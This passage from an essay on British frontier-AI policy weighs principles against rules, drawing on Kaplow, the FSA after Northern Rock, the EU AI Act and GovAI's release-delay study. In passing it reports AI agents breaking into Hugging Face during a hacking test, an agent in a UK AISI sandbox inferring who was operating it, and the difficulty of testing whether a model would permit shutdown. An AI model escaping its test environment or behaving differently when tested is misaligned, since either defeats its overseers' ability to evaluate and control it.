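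British critics want something similar. Stuart Harvey, the chief executive of a data company, told IT Pro that the UK "shouldn't need their permission" and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposes making UK AISI the regulator. The Commons business committee would instead keep it as a scientific adviser to a separate regulator, which seems better because it separates testing from punishment.

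However, a law would have helped only partly in September. Parliament could require developers to let UK AISI test a model before selling it in Britain. That would work well for a model meant for British customers, since a company that refused would lose those sales. But it would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to anyone in Britain.

A British law requiring companies to share models before selling them would also be weak if the US government told a company not to share. The company would probably obey the US government and delay the British launch. British users would be safer from that model, but UK AISI would learn nothing about it. The 2024 memorandum between the two governments did not prevent the September request, and a new memorandum might not prevent a similar one.

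Britain's best protection against losing access to American models is probably that its institute is useful to the US. UK AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget, and the flaws it finds in American models would otherwise affect American hospitals and banks too. This gives the US government a practical reason to keep sharing models, though it could stop at any time.

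## Are principles or rules better for frontier AI?

If Parliament or Congress gives a regulator power over frontier developers, it will have to decide how precisely to word their duties. A principle states an aim and leaves the company to decide how to meet it, while a rule states in advance what the company must or must not do. Frontier AI probably needs rules for things like incident reports, where good practice is already fairly clear, and principles for risks that nobody can measure well yet. But principles only work if somebody competent checks how companies apply them, and no British regulator has that job for frontier development.

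### One duty, written two ways

Suppose a legislature wants to stop AI models from breaking into other people's computers. It could write the duty as a principle or as a rule:

- **Principle:** A developer must manage serious cyber risk from its models.
- **Rule:** Before releasing a model, a developer must run these five hacking tests on it with its safeguards off. It must report any unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems within 72 hours.

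An official can check in an afternoon whether a company ran the tests the rule requires. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, so a developer could obey the first half of the rule by running the same test that caused the accident.

The principle would cover a badly isolated test environment even if its drafters had never thought of one. But the company could still sincerely claim to have managed the risk, and the two sides might argue for months about what was reasonable.

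*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares a 70 mph speed limit with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Everyone knows what the limit means, but 70 mph is too fast in thick fog and may be needlessly slow on an empty motorway. Lawyers call a rule under-inclusive if it misses harmful behaviour, and over-inclusive if it catches harmless behaviour.

Companies can also obey a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. Schuett and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. An AI system could also behave differently during a test without any dishonesty by the company, since an agent in one of UK AISI's sandboxes worked out for itself who was operating it.

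### Specific, binding and strict

How specific a duty is, whether it is binding and how much it demands are separate questions, but people often use "principles-based" to mean voluntary or lenient. This may be because the UK's five AI principles place no duty on companies. The last two duties in this table are invented.

| Duty | Specific? | Binding? | Strict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British banks must avoid causing customers foreseeable harm | No | Yes | Fairly |
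| Companies that signed the White House accord are to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| A developer may release a model only if the risk of catastrophe is negligible | No | Yes | Very |
| A developer must file a one-page safety form every year | Yes | Yes | No |

A government that wants weak regulation can write an undemanding rule as easily as a vague principle. Similarly, someone who thinks Britain is too soft on developers could ask Parliament to make the principles binding, rather than object to principles themselves.

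### Kaplow's cost comparison

The best-known economic analysis of the choice is Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). His "standards" are roughly what writers on AI policy call principles. He distinguishes the two by timing, since lawmakers decide what a rule means before anyone acts, whereas a court or regulator decides what a standard means afterwards. He treats the amount of detail as a separate matter, so a rule can be simple or very detailed.

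A rule takes more work to write because somebody has to research the question properly in advance, but each case is then easy to decide. A standard takes less work to write, but every company has to pay for advice on what it means, and an official or judge has to think about each case afresh.

Suppose a rule costs 10 units to write and 0.1 to apply to each case, while a standard costs 1 to write and 1 to apply to each case. For *n* cases, the rule costs 10 + 0.1*n* and the standard costs 1 + *n*, so they cost the same at 10 cases.

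| Cases | Cost of the rule | Cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.3 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 20 | 101 |

This is why speed limits are rules, since millions of people drive every day. A rule for frontier AI would apply to far fewer cases. If five companies each release one new frontier model a year, the rule takes two years to break even. If the technology changes so fast that officials must rewrite the rule every year, the rule costs 10.5 a year and never breaks even, because the standard costs only 5 a year after the first year.

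There may be more cases than that, though. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, counted 375 language model releases by four companies in eight years, or about 47 a year. Many of those were not frontier models, but a regulator might also have to deal with training runs, internal uses and accidents.

These costs hardly matter if a single mistake can be disastrous. Suppose a serious accident costs 1,000 units, and the rule and the standard each cost 11 to write and apply over 10 cases. If the rule lets a dangerous model through 1% of the time and the standard does so 2% of the time, the expected losses are 100 and 200, so the rule is much better. But if the rule's tests measure the wrong thing and the error rates are reversed, the standard is better by the same amount. For frontier AI, the choice should therefore depend mostly on which approach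 catches more dangerous models.

The timing of enforcement also matters more than it does for most laws. A principle can deter a company even if a court settles its meaning only after an accident, because the company knows it may have to pay. But the deterrent is weaker if the damage would far exceed what the company could pay, and a court cannot recall an open-weight model. A regulator would therefore have to apply the principle to each model before release. That costs more per case, but it should be affordable with so few developers.

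### What happened in British finance

Britain has already used binding principles to regulate finance, where mistakes are expensive. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated the industry until 2013, had 11 short principles, including that firms should act with integrity and treat customers fairly. The FSA could fine a firm for breaching a principle even if the firm had broken no detailed rule.

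The FSA also had thousands of pages of detailed rules. In about 2007 its chief executive, John Tiner, wanted to replace many of them with principles. According to the trade publication Compliance Week, he called this "the natural next step in the evolution of our regulatory system".

Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, studied principles-based regulation as the financial crisis was becoming acute. *Forms and paradoxes of principles-based regulation* (Black, 2008) describes how supporters said that principles gave firms room to innovate, while critics said they were simply lax regulation. Black separates having principles in the rulebook from supervising firms in a way that makes the principles meaningful, and a regulator can do either without the other.

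Black also identifies several paradoxes. One is that principles need enforcement to be credible, but too much enforcement can destroy the approach. If a regulator often punishes firms for breaching a vague duty, firms will ask for detailed rules so that they know what is required. Black calls trust the ultimate paradox. Principles can help a regulator and firms to trust each other, but they may not work at all unless some trust already exists.

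In September 2007 the mortgage lender Northern Rock suffered the first run on a British bank in more than a century. It had relied on short-term borrowing from financial markets, which had stopped lending. The FSA's new chief executive, Hector Sants, still said the regulator would keep its principles-based programme, as *Sants stands by FSA principles-based approach* reported.

He sounded very different in March 2009, after the government had rescued several large banks. He said that a principles-based approach did not work with people who had no principles, and that people should be "very frightened of the FSA". The law firm Katten's *FSA Chief Executive Signals Regulatory Sea Change Intensive Supervision* (2009) quotes his plan to hire 280 more specialists and supervisors by the end of the year, a 30% increase in supervisory capacity.

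Sants also explained that things had gone wrong because nobody before the crisis had thought it was the regulator's job to question a bank's overall business strategy, according to *People should be frightened of FSA, says Sants*. In future the FSA would assess senior managers' judgements and step in if those judgements were likely to cause harm. It would also rely less on information from managers. Professional Adviser's *FSA admits weakness of 'principles-based' regulation* reports that Sants preferred branch visits and "mystery shopping", in which inspectors pose as customers.

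Black (2010), in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation*, points out that detailed rules did not do much better than principles in the financial crisis, although the reputation of principles took a "severe battering". International agreements already set out how much capital banks needed for different kinds of loan, and banks repackaged loans to reduce the capital they needed.

Britain has since used both principles and rules. The FSA's successors kept its principles and added to them, for example with a duty to avoid foreseeable harm to customers. Parliament also made large banks separate ordinary deposits from their riskier business, which is much more like a rule.

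The most useful lesson for AI is that supervisors should examine whether a company's decisions are sensible, as well as whether its controls work. The auditors in the White House accord will check whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". An auditor doing the same at Northern Rock could have approved the bank's controls without asking whether its borrowing was sensible.

The comparison has limits, because the FSA oversaw tens of thousands of firms, while an AI regulator could assign a whole team to each leading developer. But Northern Rock was large enough to have its own supervisors, so having enough staff for each company doesn't guarantee that supervisors will ask the right questions.

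### The case for starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues think governments should begin with binding principles, such as a duty to reduce the risks from frontier models to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent experts would closely check how each company meets them, and governments would urgently build up their regulators' expertise. Governments would probably replace more of the principles with rules as good practice became clearer.

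The argument for principles is that nobody knows exactly what makes a frontier model safe enough, so a detailed rule written now could easily require the wrong thing. Developers know the most about their own models and employ many of the best safety researchers, so they should choose the methods. But competition pushes them to spend too little on safety, so somebody else should judge the results.

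That can work only if judging a safety plan is easier than writing one. The chapter argues that it is much easier, just as a mathematician can check a proof she could not have found herself. A developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices, which is similar to what Dario Amodei proposed for outside evaluators in 2026.

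The chapter lists seven assumptions behind this advice. They have held up fairly well since 2024, but not equally well.

| Assumption in 2024 | Does it hold in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Yes |
| Many safety practices are still new | Yes for controlling a model's aims, less so for isolating a test environment |
| Developers are best placed to invent safety measures | Mostly, though outside reviewers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring |
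| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Yes |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Yes for most regulators, but UK AISI could now advise one |
| Regulators are better at judging companies' measures than at writing detailed rules | Probably, but governments have hardly tried it with frontier AI |
| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Yes for the richest, less so for a start-up that trains one large model |

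If the assumptions fail, Schuett and colleagues accept that stricter wording might be better. A law could specify how companies may train models, list capabilities that models must not have, or limit training compute. The Sanders–Casar bill does the last two. The bill would make sense if legislators already knew which capabilities were too dangerous and how to measure them. But its ban on models that can deceive humans might cover almost any chatbot, so they don't seem to know that yet.

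American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from detailed rules towards principles. The rules had failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and critics also considered them too burdensome. The first nuclear regulators knew more about the technology than industry did, because the US military had developed it. AI regulators, however, start with less knowledge than the companies, which makes it riskier to begin with detailed rules.

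Some duties can start as rules. The chapter says governments can already specify, for example, the types of information that developers must report. But it says it is too early for detailed rules on checking training data, because nobody fully understands what risks a dataset can create.

By the same reasoning, a few more duties are now ready to become rules. A 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is clear, and companies can meet it. A law could also require a developer to check that a test environment has no working route to the internet before it puts a hacking agent inside. But a legislature could not yet write a reliable test for whether a much more capable model would let people shut it down.

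### Objections and later proposals

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) applies similar ideas to Britain and proposes a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development. Markus Anderljung co-wrote both chapters, so the later one is not independent support for the earlier one.

A serious objection to principles is that companies already set their own safety thresholds, as the Commons business committee heard. If the law requires only that risk be "acceptable", a company that wants to release a model has a reason to accept more risk.

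One solution is to specify the result but not the method. Ministers could require a developer to show that the yearly chance of its models causing more than 1,000 deaths is below 1 in 100,000, and leave the company to work out how. Aviation and nuclear regulators use targets like this. For frontier AI, though, nobody can yet estimate such a small probability with much confidence. A number could make a guess look scientific, so the regulator would still have to use its judgement.

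Another objection is that a broad framework can itself be hard to change. The University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* describes research that criticises the EU's AI law as too heavy and politically difficult to adjust. According to the research, American state laws are better because they are more concrete and easier for other states to copy if they work.

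That is a good argument for small laws and for letting a regulator update the details without new legislation. It is weaker as a case against principles for frontier developers, because the study's examples of concrete state rules include deepfakes and the labelling of AI content, where legislators can describe the harm fairly precisely.

### How specific are the actual laws?

Most actual laws and proposals combine the two approaches. This table runs roughly from the least specific to the most.

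| Instrument | What it specifies | Who supplies the detail | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK's five principles | Broad aims, such as safety and fairness | Existing regulators | No |
| EU AI Act's duties for the most capable models | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | A code of practice, or the company | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report incidents by set deadlines | Mostly the company | Yes |
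| EU code of practice | Steps for managing risk, and deadlines for reports | Independent experts, who drafted it for the EU | No, but following it helps to show compliance with the act |
| Sanders–Casar pause | No training above 10^25 operations | The bill itself | Yes, if Congress passed it |

The EU's approach to frontier models is only partly rules-based, though people often contrast it with Britain's on those grounds. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, those serious enough to affect society as a whole, but it does not say exactly how. This level of specificity is close to what Schuett and colleagues recommend. The bigger difference from Britain is that the EU's duties are binding and apply to the developer.

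The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives much of the detail. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by an American think tank, notes that the code's reporting deadlines depend on how severe an incident is. For example, a developer has two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure and up to 15 days to report some other harms. A company can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but must then show in another way that it obeys the act.

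The EU also shows how a government can regulate American developers that sell to its residents. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, explains that a foreign developer must appoint a representative in the EU before it puts a frontier model on the market there. Britain could require the same for models sold to British customers.

Another part of the EU act covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment, and relies more on detailed technical standards. Those standards were not ready in time. In May 2026, after six months of work, negotiators agreed to postpone the duties for standalone systems from August 2026 to December 2027, according to the newsletter AI Central. The delay is an example of the cost Kaplow associates with writing rules, and companies had to plan for deadlines that kept changing.

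SB 53 avoids much of that drawback by letting each company write its own rules, but those rules may be undemanding. A compute limit doesn't give companies that choice, but compute is only a crude measure of danger.

### Does lighter regulation help innovation?

British ministers have defended principles mainly by arguing that rules would hold back innovation. The best evidence on this, GovAI's June 2026 study of release delays, doesn't support the claim very well.

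The study covered language models released by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compared what was available in the US, the EU and the UK, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay. It found that 11% of releases were delayed or withheld in the EU and 7% in the UK, the figures Elle Smith cited against the AI clause.

GovAI found 68 cases in all, apparently counting a model twice if its developer held it back from both markets. It tentatively identified regulation as the main cause of 56, or 82%. In nine others, the main causes included shortages of computing power, poor support for local languages, and products that were not ready.

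Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially its effect on training with personal data. Models that handled pictures, sound or live video seemed to face more difficulty than text-only models. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, emphasised that the researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused delays. But the relevant part of the act had applied for only ten months, and the EU could not enforce it until August 2026, after the study's data ended.

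The gap of four percentage points between Britain and the EU is a poor guide to the likely effect of a British frontier AI act, because both have broadly the same data protection law, which Britain kept when it left the EU. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, reports that the researchers attribute the gap to the EU enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how it applied to language models.

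European data protection law suggests that principles are not always better for business. It relies heavily on principles, such as using data fairly and collecting no more than necessary. The law was binding and the penalties were large, but nobody was sure what it meant for training a chatbot. A clear rule might have allowed companies to release their models sooner.

The headline figures also overstate how serious the delays were. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on a widely used index of AI capabilities. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was ranked first, but software developers there could build products with it from the start. Meta held back about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, the highest rates of the four companies. Delays became less common over time, and there were none for publicly released models in the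 first five months of 2026.

The study has not been formally peer reviewed, and a company that delays a product may find it convenient to blame regulators. The study also measures when people can use a model, not how much innovation takes place. A British start-up might lose a month waiting for an American model, or use that month to sell its own.

The evidence on investment decisions is weaker. Harris Poll surveyed 500 chief executives of large companies in Britain, France, Germany and the US for the AI software company Dataiku. Data Centre Solutions' *UK CEOs push ahead with AI as European rivals struggle with regulation* reports that 26% of those in Britain had delayed an AI project because of unclear or changing regulation, compared with 59% in France. ITPro's *UK firms are pulling ahead of EU competitors in the AI race* reports that about 20% in Britain had cancelled one because of regulatory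 uncertainty, compared with about 33% in Germany and 40% in France.

These figures fit the ministers' argument, but they don't isolate the effect of regulation. France and Germany both apply the EU AI Act, so the act alone can't explain the difference between them. The executives' reasons were also self-reported, and Dataiku sells AI software to large companies. The questions were about uncertainty, which a clear and strict law might reduce. Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025) makes the opposite prediction to Dataiku, that investors and developers will lose trust in Britain if it has no clear statutory rules.

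Researchers will soon be able to run a better test by comparing release delays in the EU, which can now enforce its duties on frontier models, with those in Britain, which has no such duties. For example, if the share of releases delayed rose from 5% to 9% in the EU and from 5% to 6% in Britain, the extra three percentage points would be a rough estimate of the AI Act's effect. Researchers could also compare investment or compliance costs at companies just above and just below a legal threshold, but there are so few frontier developers that one company's decision could change the result.

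The largest recent interruption to British access came from the American export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026, not from British or European regulation. GovAI cites these controls and suggests that American national security policy may now be the greater barrier.
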